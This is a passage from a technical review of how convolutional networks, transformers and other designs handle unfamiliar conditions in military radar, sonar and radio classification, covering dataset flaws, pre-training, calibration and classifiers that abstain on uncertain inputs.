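Milligan reports that a CNN was 93% accurate on MSTAR and 41% accurate on ATRNet-STAR, and attributes the fall to off-centre and rotated targets. The results tables do not fit this explanation. The paper states that the same trained network produced both results, but the first table has seven classes and the second has ten, and a network trained on seven classes has no output for any others.

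The ten classes in the second table are also MSTAR's military vehicles, such as the T-72 and BMP-2, whereas ATRNet-STAR's vehicles are all civilian. The 50-type test adds those ten, but their images come from MSTAR. Milligan cites ATRNet-STAR as a 2020 report from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, but it is a Chinese dataset from 2025. One entry in the table is also arithmetically impossible, because a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.46 give an F1 score of 0.38, not 0.47. The 41% therefore can't be used as evidence about ATRNet-STAR.

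### What the tests leave unsettled

Nobody has published how well a network identifies vehicles in woodland after training there. The matched test's training set includes some woodland images, but woodland makes up only 4.2% of the dataset. A network could score 96.0% overall with only about 4% of the woodland images right, if it got every other image right. Training on many images from some woods and testing on the same vehicles in different woods would help show whether the trees were unfamiliar or hid too much of the vehicles.

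The woodland test also leaves out some of the hardest cases. The bare-soil set has all 4,224 images expected from 11 target types, 12 azimuths, four depression angles, two bands and four polarisations, but the woodland set has only 4,047. Liu and colleagues say annotators could not label some heavily hidden targets, which probably accounts for most of the 177 missing images.

The scene test changes the viewing angles as well as the scene. Its training images are 30° apart in azimuth, while the city images are 5° apart, so many city views fall between the training angles. This probably reduces accuracy somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of the loss, because the factory images are also nominally 30° apart and ConvNeXt did even worse on them.

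None of the splits sets aside individual vehicles, so they do not test whether a network would recognise another vehicle of the same type with different equipment. They also do not directly measure combined shifts, though a drone over an unfamiliar town may encounter a new scene, depression angle and azimuth at once.

### Later results on the same tests

When training and test conditions match, *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.4% accuracy on the 50-type test, up from 85.2% for the original SARATR-X. Accuracy on new scenes, viewing angles and sensors has also risen sharply, but the largest gains come from transformers with extensive pre-training.

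Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, took DINOv2, a transformer pre-trained on photographs, and continued its training on 367,285 unlabelled radar images. They trained it to give similar outputs for different crops of an image and for copies with added speckle. They then froze the network and trained small additional layers on the labelled images. The table also includes AFRL-DINOv2, an earlier radar version of the same transformer.

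| Test | ConvNeXt | AFRL-DINOv2 | XuanJian-DINOSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes | 16.5% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| New depression angles | 43.1% | 63.8% | 71.3% |
| New azimuths | 21.1% | 66.0% | 77.2% |
| New band | 88.4% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| New polarisations | 83.1% | 95.5% | 96.6% |

At least 56 percentage points of ConvNeXt's error at new azimuths were therefore avoidable. The images contained enough information to identify more than three-quarters of the vehicles, even with labelled examples from only a 60° sector.

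These scores may not carry over to places from which no images exist. Wu and colleagues say they excluded test images from pre-training, but they also list all 68,091 training images of the matched 40-type test among the pre-training data. The training set for new scenes has only 19,584 images, so at least 48,507 of the 77,791 scene-test images must have been in the pre-training data, without labels. By Shaya's counts, the same is true of 52,260 of the 74,855 test images at new depression angles.

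Pre-training without labels could make the new scenes and angles familiar to the network, although it could not teach it which vehicle was which. The results are therefore better evidence of what a military could achieve by collecting unlabelled images of an area before using the network there than of how the network would perform on a first flight over new ground. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to training with added speckle, but they measured its separate effect on classification only under matched conditions, where it raised accuracy from 94.0% to 96.7%.

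A new scene was still the hardest change to handle, even with this preparation. XuanJian-DINOSAR misidentified just over half the vehicles in the city and the factory, and 65% of those in woodland.

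## Whether convolution is the cause

Accuracy in new scenes fell sharply for transformers as well as CNNs, so convolution can't be the only cause. It could still contribute, because it rests on assumptions that are partly wrong for radar, sonar and radio data. Several other designs have scored higher than ordinary CNNs, but the gain can come from a different architecture, from more or better training data, or from physical knowledge that the designers built in, and published comparisons often change two of these at once.

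### Two assumptions

A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring values, which assumes that nearby values are related. It also applies the same weights at every position, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both assumptions reduce the number of weights. A 3 by 3 filter needs nine weights to turn a 128 by 128 image into a map of the same size, while a layer connecting every pixel to every output would need 16,384 × 16,384, or about 268 million. Such a layer would also have to learn to recognise a bright corner separately at each position, and a few dozen training images are far too few for that.

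A convolutional network can usually still work when its assumptions about the data are wrong. Later layers combine distant values, and final layers that connect every input to every output can treat the same pattern differently in different places. But the network then has to learn from data what a better-suited design would have built in.

Radar images fit convolution's two assumptions fairly well: that nearby pixels are related, and that a pattern looks the same wherever it appears in the image. A metal corner on a vehicle fills a few adjoining pixels, and it makes much the same pattern if the vehicle parks ten metres further along. That helps explain why the CNN in Malmgren-Hansen and colleagues' simulations handled shifted targets.

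Neither assumption covers rotation. In a photograph taken from directly overhead, turning a truck by 90° turns its image by 90°, so a developer can create extra training examples by rotating old ones. In a radar image, the shadow always falls on the side away from the radar, and the beam hits different plates and corners when the truck turns. Rotating the old image would therefore put the shadow in the wrong direction and show bright points the radar would not have recorded. A CNN needs real or simulated examples at the new heading, but so does any other network without a model of how the echoes change.

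Spectrograms fit convolution's assumptions along the time axis but not along the frequency axis. A line at 50 Hz and one at 500 Hz usually come from different machinery, but a filter responds to both in the same way. Related lines can also be far apart. If eight propeller blades pass a point every second, they may produce lines at 8, 16, 24 and 32 Hz, which are too widely spaced for a small filter to cover together. When the ship speeds up by a quarter, the lines move to 10, 20, 30 and 40 Hz, so the pattern stretches. A logarithmic frequency axis removes this stretching without any change to the network, because every line then moves the same distance, log 1.25.

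A radio recording can start at any moment, so a pattern should mean the same thing wherever it appears in the recording. A frequency error in the receiver makes this untrue. An error of 1% of the sampling rate turns the phase by 3.6° per sample, so after 50 samples the same symbol arrives with the opposite phase, and a filter that gave 1 now gives −1. But the decision trees in Yin and colleagues' tests performed no better than the CNN with the larger frequency error, so the problem isn't specific to convolution.

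### Transformers with the same starting point

A transformer cuts an image into patches and calculates, for each patch, how much weight to give every other patch. It can link opposite ends of a vehicle in its first layer, but it has to learn from examples which links are useful.

The ATRNet-STAR tests compare a CNN, ConvNeXt, with a transformer, HiViT, fairly directly, because Liu and colleagues started both from weights learned on photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate in six of the seven classification tests, including by 18 percentage points on a new radar band and 12 at new depression angles. HiViT led only at new azimuths, by less than two points. The comparison isn't perfect, because Liu and colleagues froze some of the transformers' early layers after finding that full training led to overfitting. But the overfitting itself results from transformers' weaker built-in assumptions.

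SARATR-X uses the same HiViT architecture with additional pre-training on radar images. This pre-training raised accuracy by about ten points under matched conditions on 40 vehicle types, and by 17 to 19 points on a new band or new polarisations. The gain was 8.5 points at new depression angles, but less than four in new scenes and at new azimuths, the two tests where accuracy was lowest.

### How SARATR-X learns from unlabelled images

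Pre-training hides some patches of each image and trains the network to predict what they contain. *SARATR-X* starts from a network pre-trained this way on photographs, then continues with radar images. Speckle complicates the second step. Its grain is random, so a network trained to predict the exact brightness of a hidden pixel is penalized for errors it cannot avoid.

SARATR-X predicts edge strengths instead. For each pixel, software averages the brightness on the left and on the right, then takes the logarithm of the ratio of these averages to get *G*ₕ. It does the same above and below to get *G*ᵥ, and the edge strength is √(*G*ₕ² + *G*ᵥ²). Where grass with an average brightness of 10 meets grass with an average of 20, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69, the same as for two parts of a vehicle with averages of 1,000 and 2,000. Subtraction would give 10 and 1,000, and because speckle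 grows with brightness, it would produce many false edges on bright metal. The software repeats the calculation with windows 19, 27 and 35 pixels wide to suit targets of different sizes. It computes the averages with fixed convolution filters, so even this transformer depends on convolution during its training.

The researchers compared three networks on 25 types of vehicle, ship and aircraft, with five labelled images per type. They froze each pre-trained network and trained only a small final classifier. All the networks in the table learned by predicting hidden parts of images, without the ratio-based edges.

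| Network | Pre-trained on photographs | Pre-trained on radar | Photographs, then radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 (CNN) | 47.2% | 52.7% | 54.7% |
| ViT (transformer) | 50.7% | 54.1% | 65.8% |
| HiViT (transformer) | 53.0% | 64.9% | 71.5% |

The effect of architecture depends on the pre-training, so no single figure describes it. HiViT beat the CNN by 6 to 17 points after some kinds of pre-training, but the CNN beat HiViT, 52.5% to 49.0%, after pre-training on labelled photographs. ViT was barely better than the CNN after pre-training on radar alone.

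*SARATR-X* attributes the CNN's lower scores partly to repeated downsampling, which loses small targets, whereas HiViT begins with patches of only 4 by 4 pixels. A CNN can do without downsampling, as Joshi and Prix showed with gravitational waves. Freezing the networks may also have put the CNN at a disadvantage, since retraining all its layers could have adapted its features to the new task.

The choice of what to predict mattered at least as much. With HiViT pre-trained on radar images alone, predicting ratio-based edges gave 76.0%, against 64.9% for pixel values and 58.2% for a standard edge description based on subtraction. The network and images were the same each time, so the 11-point gain over pixel values came from choosing a target that accounts for how speckle behaves. With pre-training on photographs as well, the gain was five points.

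CNNs can also benefit from unlabelled radar images. On the standard MSTAR test with five labelled images per type, the best listed method without unlabelled data reached 75.2% accuracy. BIDFC, which pre-trains the CNN ResNet-18 on unlabelled images, reached 90.3%, and SARATR-X, a transformer, reached 95.9%. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require a transformer.

In the paper's robustness tests, again with five labelled images per type, SARATR-X beat the best earlier method by 24 points when the depression angle changed and by 15 when the version changed, but by only 4 when the configuration changed. The earlier methods had no comparable set of extra radar images.

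### Radar phase and scattering models

Most networks for radar images use the strength of the echoes and discard their phase. A complex-valued CNN keeps both by storing each pixel as a complex number. If two neighbouring pixels each have a strength of 1, a filter with weights 1, 1 gives an output of strength 2 when their phases match and 0 when they are opposite. A network that receives only the strengths gets 1, 1 both times, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

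Liu and colleagues tested a complex-valued network called MS-CVNet on ATRNet-STAR. MS-CVNet identified 26.1% of vehicles in new scenes and 20.2% in woodland, well above ConvNeXt in both. But it scored 80.9% in the matched 40-type test, 15 points below ConvNeXt, and 49.0% on new polarisations, 34 points below. LDSF, the other network that uses phase, showed the same pattern.

Phase may not explain the better results even on new scenes, because HDANet, which uses only brightness, did better there than MS-CVNet and LDSF. HDANet is trained to outline the target, which gives it extra information about where the vehicle is. Liu and colleagues list photograph pre-training for ConvNeXt but not for HDANet, MS-CVNet or LDSF, so each of these three differs from ConvNeXt in training as well as in architecture.

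Other hybrids add a physical model that describes a vehicle as a set of reflecting points, each with a position and a shape. Designers can give the network the list of points alongside the image, use the list to guide training, or use the model to set the first filters of a complex-valued CNN. Most of the hybrids keep the CNN. Zhou and colleagues describe combining physics with learning as the field's current stage, after periods dominated first by physical models and then by statistical learning.

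The gain from such a model depends on the method it is used with. In the 2025 experiments with wrong MSTAR training labels, adding reflecting points helped one method but harmed another. These results provide little evidence about robustness to new terrain.

### Learnable sound filters

Sonar software usually makes a spectrogram with fixed frequency bands. CATFISH, a ship classifier described in *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik, 2025), learns its bands from the raw recording. Each of its 96 filters is a short tone that fades in and out, and training adjusts its frequency and bandwidth. Sliding these filters along the recording is also a convolution, but it has far fewer trainable weights than a standard convolution, which learns every value in each filter. The output then goes into an ordinary CNN, EfficientNet-B0.

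The data were one-second clips from the VTUAD dataset, recorded in the Strait of Georgia with ships up to 2, 3 or 4 km away. An earlier classifier with fixed filters scored 93% to 95% on each set of distances alone but 84.1% on all three together, where CATFISH scored 96.6%. The table shows the effect of adding attention pooling, which learns which parts of the spectrogram to emphasise, and of adding measurements of the water's temperature, salinity and related properties.

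| Final pooling | Sound only | Sound and water measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the maximum | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Attention | 96.2% | 96.6% |

Elsborg and colleagues credit the learnable filters with most of the 12-point gain. The simplest version of CATFISH does beat the earlier classifier by 7.5 points, but the two also use different networks, and the published tests include no version with fixed filters. The water measurements are also a doubtful source of improvement, because temperature and salinity change over time and could reveal when a clip was recorded, and hence which ship was probably there.

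The network learned physically sensible filters. In the set with the nearest ships, roughly the 60 lowest-frequency filters helped to separate tugs from background noise. In the set that reached 4 km, only about the ten lowest did, as one would expect, since high frequencies fade faster in water.

CATFISH was robust to a mixture of distances at one site, all of which were in its training data. Handling a new distance, harbour or ship is harder. On VTUAD, another network's accuracy roughly halved when Hashemi and colleagues tested it on new ships.

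### Tensor networks

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (Scharf, Trenti and colleagues, 2026) classifies MSTAR images with a tensor network, a method from quantum physics that has no sliding filters. It reduces the images to 32 by 32 pixels and turns each pixel value *x*, between 0 and 1, into the pair cos(π*x*/2), sin(π*x*/2). The classifier gives a weight to every product of one number from each pair. With 1,024 pixels there are 2¹⁰²⁴ products, too many weights to store, so a tree of small linked tables approximates the weights.

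One model scored 99.05% on eight MSTAR classes when the images were split randomly into training and test sets. The robustness tests covered data poisoning, the deliberate planting of false cues in training data. In the first test, one background pixel had a value that depended on the vehicle class. A model trained on these images scored 99.3% on test images with the same cue but 92.7% on clean ones. The second test multiplied each class's background by a faint noise pattern specific to that class, and the model scored 99.9% on images with the patterns and 82.2% on clean ones.

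The tensor network learned the planted cues, much as a CNN might. Its advantage is that a developer can find them without clean test images by calculating each pixel's entropy, −Σ *α*² log *α*², where the *α* values measure how strongly the pixel is linked to the rest of the model. A pixel with a single *α* value of 1 has an entropy of 0 and plays no part in the decision. The planted pixel had by far the highest entropy.

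Scharf and colleagues also found higher entropies around the vehicle than in the background of the original MSTAR images, and they conclude that the model mostly ignored the background. That conclusion is less certain, because hundreds of low-entropy background pixels could together hold a lot of information. They did not run the same tests on a CNN, so their results don't show which kind of network is harder to poison.

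### Buried threats and hand-designed features

Convolutional networks have a longer history of comparison with hand-designed methods in ground-penetrating radar. A vehicle pushes a row of antennas over the ground, each of which sends pulses down and records the echoes. Placed side by side, the recordings form an image in which a buried mine appears as an arch, because the antenna approaches the mine and then moves away.

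The arch formed by a mine's echo has the same shape wherever the mine lies along the track, as convolution assumes, but the shape changes with depth. When the antenna moves 20 cm sideways from directly above an object 10 cm down, its distance to the object grows by 12 cm, from 10 cm to about 22 cm (√(10² + 20²)). For an object 30 cm down, the distance grows by only 6 cm, so the arch is flatter. Uneven ground distorts the arch further. In *Using Image Processing Methods to Improve the Detection of Buried Explosive Threats*, Sakaguchi (2016) notes that one extra centimetre of soil can shift an echo by 13 time samples.

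The largest evaluation brought together four universities and the company Chemring. Malof, Reichman and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Advanced Discrimination Algorithms for Buried Threat Detection*, tested four algorithms on 120,000 square metres of scans from 13 lanes at two US sites. The scanning vehicle made 90 passes and drove over buried threats 4,552 times. Each algorithm was trained on twelve lanes and tested on the thirteenth, and this was repeated until every lane had been the test lane. This is stricter than a random split because, for any given test, no buried object appeared in both the training and test data.

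None of the four algorithms was best at every false-alarm rate. A method with filters at several scales did best on deeply buried threats, and one that described edges in horizontal slices usually did best on the rest. Multiplying the four scores together improved detection at every false-alarm rate in the tested range, so no single method used all the useful information. The published curves omit the actual false-alarm rates to protect secret details of the system.

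All four algorithms used hand-designed features, and no team entered a CNN, so the evaluation cannot show which approach is better. But their first steps are much like a CNN's, and the main difference is that people chose the filters. Two of the methods slide 3 by 3 edge filters over the image, and another applies a bank of 36 larger filters. They then summarise the results over wider areas, as pooling does. If convolution were unsuited to this radar, these methods should have performed poorly too.

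Hand-designed features can also carry over wrong assumptions from photographs. The weakest of the four methods used a histogram of edge directions, which normally evens out differences in contrast between parts of a picture. This helps with unevenly lit photographs, but strong contrast underground is often a sign of a buried object. Reichman, Collins and Malof (2018), in *gprHOG and the popularity of Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG)*, improved detection by removing this step and averaging the features of seven neighbouring slices.

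Direct comparisons with CNNs have given conflicting results. Sakaguchi found that learned convolutional features outperformed hand-designed ones. Giovanneschi, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Dictionary Learning for Adaptive GPR Landmine Classification*, found that a CNN did worse than their own method on real radar data on anti-personnel mines. Their method learns a dictionary of typical echo shapes, describes each new echo as a weighted sum of a few of them, and passes the weights to a conventional classifier. When they randomly removed 25%, 50% or 75% of the samples, their method remained robust while the CNN's accuracy fell drastically. This experiment tested the effect of missing data, and they suggest that their training set may have been too small for a CNN.

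Other work on the same problem supports that explanation. *Reliable training of convolutional neural networks for GPR-based buried threat detection* (Jacobson, Reichman and colleagues) describes overfitting to limited data as a problem for CNNs in this field. *Some good practices for applying convolutional neural networks to buried threat detection* (Reichman, Collins and Malof, 2017) reports that pre-training and adding altered copies of the training images improved several CNNs. Sakaguchi used physics to make such copies, warping each echo as uneven ground would, and this helped most clearly when real examples were very scarce.

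Learning features from the data can also help without a CNN. *A large comparison of feature-based approaches for buried target classification* (Camilo, Collins and Malof, 2017) found that two older feature-learning methods outperformed the existing hand-designed features on data from radar pointed ahead of the vehicle.

The cleanest test of learned against fixed filters keeps the rest of the design the same. Malof, Bralich and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the histogram of oriented gradient feature for threat detection*, rebuilt the edge-direction histogram as a small CNN and then trained its weights. The trained network detected more threats than the untrained version and was much easier to train than a standard CNN. It started from a sensible hand-designed structure, and training corrected the details. But the edge-direction histogram was a weak baseline, and beating it does not show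 that a CNN would beat the best methods from the thirteen-lane evaluation.

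## Whether a network can tell when it is likely to be wrong

All the designs compared so far make errors in heavy noise or new scenes, so it matters whether those errors come with a warning. The warning could be a drop in the network's confidence or a separate check that flags inputs unlike the training data. Both kinds of warning have worked fairly well on familiar signals in noise, but much less well on new targets and places.

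### From scores to stated probabilities

The softmax function divides a total probability of 100% among the known classes. Its confidence shows how much better one class fits than the others, but not whether any of them fits well. Suppose a sensor reads 0 on average for trucks and 4 for tanks, with noise of standard deviation 1. If the two types are equally common, the odds that a reading of *x* came from a tank rather than a truck are *e*^(4(*x* − 2)) to 1. At a reading of 4, the probability of a tank is 99.97%. At 20 it is even closer to 100%, although practically no tank would produce that reading. The object is more likely to be a building, or the sensor may be faulty. A CNN's final scores are also weighted sums, so an unusually strong feature can produce near-total confidence in one class even when the object belongs to none of them.

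Training can also make a network overconfident. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give the first class a share of 67%, and the loss is 0.41 if that class is correct. Doubling the scores doesn't change the answer, but it raises the share to 87% and cuts the loss to 0.14. A large network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by enlarging its scores. It may then be just as confident on new images, where some of its answers are wrong.

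### Calibration error

To measure calibration, testers group a network's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In this example, the weighted gaps add up to 2.4 + 0.9 + 1.5 = 4.8%.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
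|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 54% | 6 points | 2.4 |
| 80% | 300 | 77% | 3 points | 0.9 |
| 95% | 300 | 90% | 5 points | 1.5 |

For a US Air Force target-recognition system that was 25% accurate and 90% confident, the gap was 65 points.

A network can have a small calibration error overall but large errors on particular kinds of signal. Suppose it is 60% confident in each of its answers on 100 weak signals and 100 strong ones, and gets 50 of the weak signals and 70 of the strong ones right. It is right 60% of the time overall, so its overall calibration error is zero, but it is overconfident by ten points on weak signals and underconfident by ten points on strong ones.

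Yin and colleagues found this effect in their radio CNN.

| CNN's calibration error | All signals | 0 dB and below | 6 dB and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.6% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| After temperature scaling | 1.5% | 5.6% | 7.8% |

Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, chosen on held-out data. Here the number was 1.06, which slightly lowered the confidence of every answer. This reduced the error on weak signals but increased it on strong ones, which suggests that the CNN was mostly overconfident on weak signals and underconfident on strong ones. No single temperature can correct both. A receiver that mostly picks up distant transmitters would get the overconfident answers, and the 1.6% average would not show this. The decision trees in the same study had almost the same pattern of errors, so the problem is not limited to CNNs.

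Good calibration may not help an operator find the mistakes. A network that gives every answer the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated, but that confidence does not show which answers to check. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that if recalibration does not change how the answers rank by confidence, the same answers stay at the bottom of the ranking. Temperature scaling can change the ranking slightly. In their tests on photographs, it improved calibration but hardly helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Averaging five separately trained networks separated them better because it changed the ranking more.

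### Ambiguity and ignorance

A network's prediction may be uncertain because the data are ambiguous, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, or because its training data were inadequate, which they call epistemic uncertainty. If a blurred image fits a tank and a truck equally well, more training images will not resolve the ambiguity, but a sharper image might. If the image is sharp but shows a vehicle that was rare in training, more examples of that vehicle would help.

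An output of 50% tank and 50% truck could mean that the sensor data are ambiguous or that the network's training was insufficient. Comparing several networks that all fit the training data can help to separate these two causes. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is one bit for a 50–50 prediction and zero for a certain one. The part due to insufficient training is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies.

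If two networks both predict a 50–50 chance of a tank or a truck, the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the uncertainty is all ambiguity. If one gives a tank 100% probability and the other gives a truck 100%, their average is still 50–50, but the difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the uncertainty is all ignorance. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) explains that the average prediction alone mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

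This method works only if the networks disagree when they are likely to be wrong. Networks trained on the same images of tanks on sand may all learn to recognise the sand instead of the tanks, and then give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

### A Bayesian network for vehicle sounds

A Bayesian CNN applies the same idea to one design. It draws many sets of weights instead of one, favoring those that better fit the training data and some prior assumptions, and averages their predictions. In research funded by the US Army, Cobb, Jalaian and colleagues (2021) compared a Bayesian CNN with a standard CNN that had the same four convolutional layers, in *Robust Decision-Making in the Internet of Battlefield Things Using Bayesian Neural Networks*.

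The data were 223 recordings of vehicles driving past three microphones, about ten hours in all. Cobb and colleagues cut them into ten-second spectrograms and held out 40% of the recordings for testing in each of seven splits. Of the nine vehicle classes, the most common made up 32.2% of the data and the rarest, class G, made up 1.5%, or 49 examples.

Class G was treated as the most dangerous, so missing it carried a penalty of 1, and any other error carried a penalty of 0.01. Each clip then received the label with the lowest expected penalty, calculated from the network's probabilities. Suppose a network gives a clip a 96% chance of being class A, 2% of being class G and 2% of being something else. The expected penalty is 0.0202 for labelling it A and 0.0098 for labelling it G, so G is the better choice. An overconfident network that gave class G only 0.1% would still miss a clip from that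 class.

| | Standard CNN | Bayesian CNN |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, most probable label | 80.3% | 84.1% |
| Class G, most probable label | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| All vehicles, lowest-cost label | 76.5% | 73.0% |
| Class G, lowest-cost label | 74.8% | 94.4% |

The Bayesian CNN alone did little to improve accuracy on class G, the rare class. Most of the improvement came from the cost rule, which raised the standard CNN's accuracy on that class by 60 points. With the same rule, the Bayesian CNN recognised another 20% of the class-G clips.

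The Bayesian CNN also raised many more false alarms. The published costs imply that, in an average test, the rule made it relabel as class G about 170 clips of other vehicles that it had identified correctly. It found about 25 real class-G clips. At most one in eight of its class-G labels was right, compared with at most about one in four for the standard CNN. That may be acceptable when a miss has 100 times the cost of a false alarm.

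Cobb and colleagues credit the result to better-calibrated uncertainty, but they did not measure calibration error. The Bayesian CNN may have found more class-G vehicles partly because it applied that label more freely. Comparing the two networks at the same number of false alarms would show whether the Bayesian CNN's probabilities were better.

### Refusing the doubtful cases

A system can also withhold an answer when its uncertainty exceeds a set limit. The share of inputs it still answers is called its coverage. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, tested this on simulated radar pulses, with funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The last layer of their CNN compares each pulse with 20 learned examples of each class. Support for a class falls the farther a pulse is from that class's examples, so an unusual pulse can get low support for every class,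 which softmax does not allow.

On one dataset, the network was right about 95.2% of the time when it answered every pulse. When it answered 80% of them, it was right 99.7% of the time. For 1,000 pulses, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 1,000 | 952 | 48 |
| 20% refused | 800 | 798 | 2 |

Refusal prevented 46 of the 48 errors but also withheld about 154 correct answers. This trade-off is worthwhile if someone can check the refused pulses or wait for another pulse.

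On a second dataset, letting the network refuse uncertain pulses raised accuracy by up to 46 percentage points on the weakest signals. Rabie and colleagues used one uncertainty limit for all noise levels, so the system probably refused far more than 20% of the pulses at −20 dB, but they do not report the figure. Their uncertainty measure is meant to capture gaps in what the network has learned, yet it helped most where noise was the main problem, which suggests that uncertainty from those gaps is hard to separate from uncertainty due to noise in practice. The tests used the same types of pulse as the training, so they do not show how the system would handle a new kind of radar.

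When a network refuses to classify an input, another network may still be able to. *An Uncertainty-Driven Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Broad-Coverage RF Modulation Recognition* describes a system that passes uncertain signals to a slower, more accurate network. The second network can correct the first's avoidable mistakes, but not those caused by noise hiding the difference between two signal types.

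### Unfamiliar radar images

Confidence compares the known classes with one another, so a system also needs a way to recognise an input unlike anything in its training. A common method measures how far the input's values in the network's last hidden layer are from those of the nearest training image. Researchers from the US Navy, the US Air Force and the company Dynetics tested this method in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 CNNs on simulated SAMPLE images with heavy added noise and studied four closely. They set the detector's threshold at the distance that only 1% of the reference images exceeded.

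It flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise. Radar images of known vehicles were more difficult.

| Test images | Network | Flagged | Accuracy on all | Accuracy on unflagged | Accuracy on flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no added noise | B | 92.0% | 91.0% | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| Measured, familiar angles | A | 30.2% | 69.0% | 76.3% | 52.2% |
| Measured, familiar angles | D | 32.1% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 77.8% |
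| Measured, about 30° | A | 87.7% | 26.3% | 35.7% | 25.0% |
| Measured, about 30° | D | 95.6% | 80.7% | 100% | 79.8% |

Network B was right about most of the simulated images that the detector flagged, and was slightly less accurate on those the detector passed. On measured images at familiar angles, rejecting the flagged images would have raised network D's accuracy from 87.2% to 91.7%. This would have prevented 96 of 172 errors but also discarded 336 correct answers.

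At 30°, the detector flagged nearly every image for both networks, although network A was usually wrong and network D was usually right. This set had only 114 images of two vehicle types. Across all 50 networks, the share of images flagged was at most weakly related to accuracy. An unfamiliar image can be easy to classify if it still shows the features that identify the vehicle.

The recorded viewing angle is enough to flag one kind of unfamiliar image in advance, without a separate detector. When some vehicle types had no training images within 45° of the test angle, Shaya's network labeled 89.5% of their images as a type that did. Random guessing among the wrong types would have done so about 77% of the time. Shaya did not measure the network's confidence.

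### Missed shifts, false warnings and delay

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares distribution-shift detectors from three free software libraries. A CNN trained on one collection of images was 98.2% accurate on held-out images from that collection and 84.4% accurate on a second collection. The images were ordinary aerial photographs, so the results may not carry over to radar.

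Six of the detectors scored each image separately, in 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds. Given one image from each collection, they rated the unfamiliar one as more unusual 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a setting that correctly identified 95% of one kind of image, they misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. Almansour and Tonguz do not specify which kind is which, so the errors could be either false warnings on most ordinary images or missed warnings on most unfamiliar ones.

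Other detectors compared a group of 16, 32 or 64 images with the training data. These generally did better, especially with larger groups. One had a high detection rate even with 16 images, but another missed most shifts in small groups. The reported detection rates cover only groups that had shifted, so they leave out false warnings. The reported times leave out the wait for images to arrive. At one image a second, 64 images take over a minute, and by then the network may already have labelled them all. A group warning also does not identify which labels are wrong.

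Military sensors pose a further problem for group tests, because consecutive readings often come from the same target. In sonar, 16 consecutive five-second clips may all come from one ship, so their statistics can look unusual even if the sea and the hydrophone haven't changed. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Ding and Jiang, 2026) reports a related failure in methods that adjust a network to each batch of clips. Those methods were about 72% accurate when the clips were shuffled but about 42% accurate when the clips were in their recorded order. The unadjusted network was 68.8% accurate.

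### Unknown ships

Hu and colleagues trained their networks on three of the four ship types in DeepShip, then tested them on all four types and on background noise, with simulated changes in the hydrophones and the sea.

| Detector | Unknown clips refused | Known ship types refused |
|---|---|---|
| One CNN with a distance check | 17.6% | 14.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' system | 61.2% | 32.0% |

The system combines CNNs for four kinds of spectrogram and raises or lowers its limit as conditions change. It caught over three times as many clips of unknown types as the single CNN did, but still missed nearly 39% of them. It also rejected more than twice as many clips of known types.

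The system also had trouble telling a new type of ship from a new ship of a known type. It refused 30.0% of clips from ships that were in the training data, 45.1% from other ships of the same types, and 58.3% from the type left out of training. Many of its refusals therefore came from memorising individual ships, which also inflates sonar test scores. A navy using such a system would get fewer answers about new ships than about ships it had already recorded.

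### What use remains

Refusing to answer some inputs raises the accuracy of the remaining answers without improving the network, so a weak classifier might still seem usable if it refuses often enough. If a network is right about a share *a* of all inputs and answers a share *c* of them, at most *a*/*c* of its answers can be right, or all of them if *c* is no larger than *a*. Reaching this limit requires confidence scores that rank every right answer above every wrong one.

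| Network and test | Accuracy with no refusals | Most it could answer without error | Best accuracy if it answers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-pulse CNN, familiar pulses | 95.2% | 95.2% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, new depression angles | 43.1% | 43.1% | 86.2% |
| ConvNeXt, new scenes | 16.5% | 16.5% | 33.0% |

Even if ConvNeXt ranked its predictions perfectly by how likely they were to be right, it would have to refuse to classify five in six vehicles in new scenes to avoid errors. Actual ranking is worse, and it tends to deteriorate as conditions change. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on increasingly corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a new hospital. As the images differed more from the training data, the networks became less able to pick out the easy cases and made more confident errors.

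In the sonar test, about a quarter of the clips were unknown ships or noise. Judging from the published averages, Hu and colleagues' system answered roughly 60% of all clips and was right about 72% of those, compared with 58% if it had labelled every clip. That is a useful gain, but more than a quarter of the answers it gave were still wrong.

According to the theoretical paper *Learning When to Stop* (2026), no method can guarantee its accuracy under every possible shift in the data unless it makes assumptions about the shift or sometimes declines to answer. But a system that always declines also meets such a guarantee, so a promise of few errors means little unless it comes with a stated coverage, the share of inputs the system answers.

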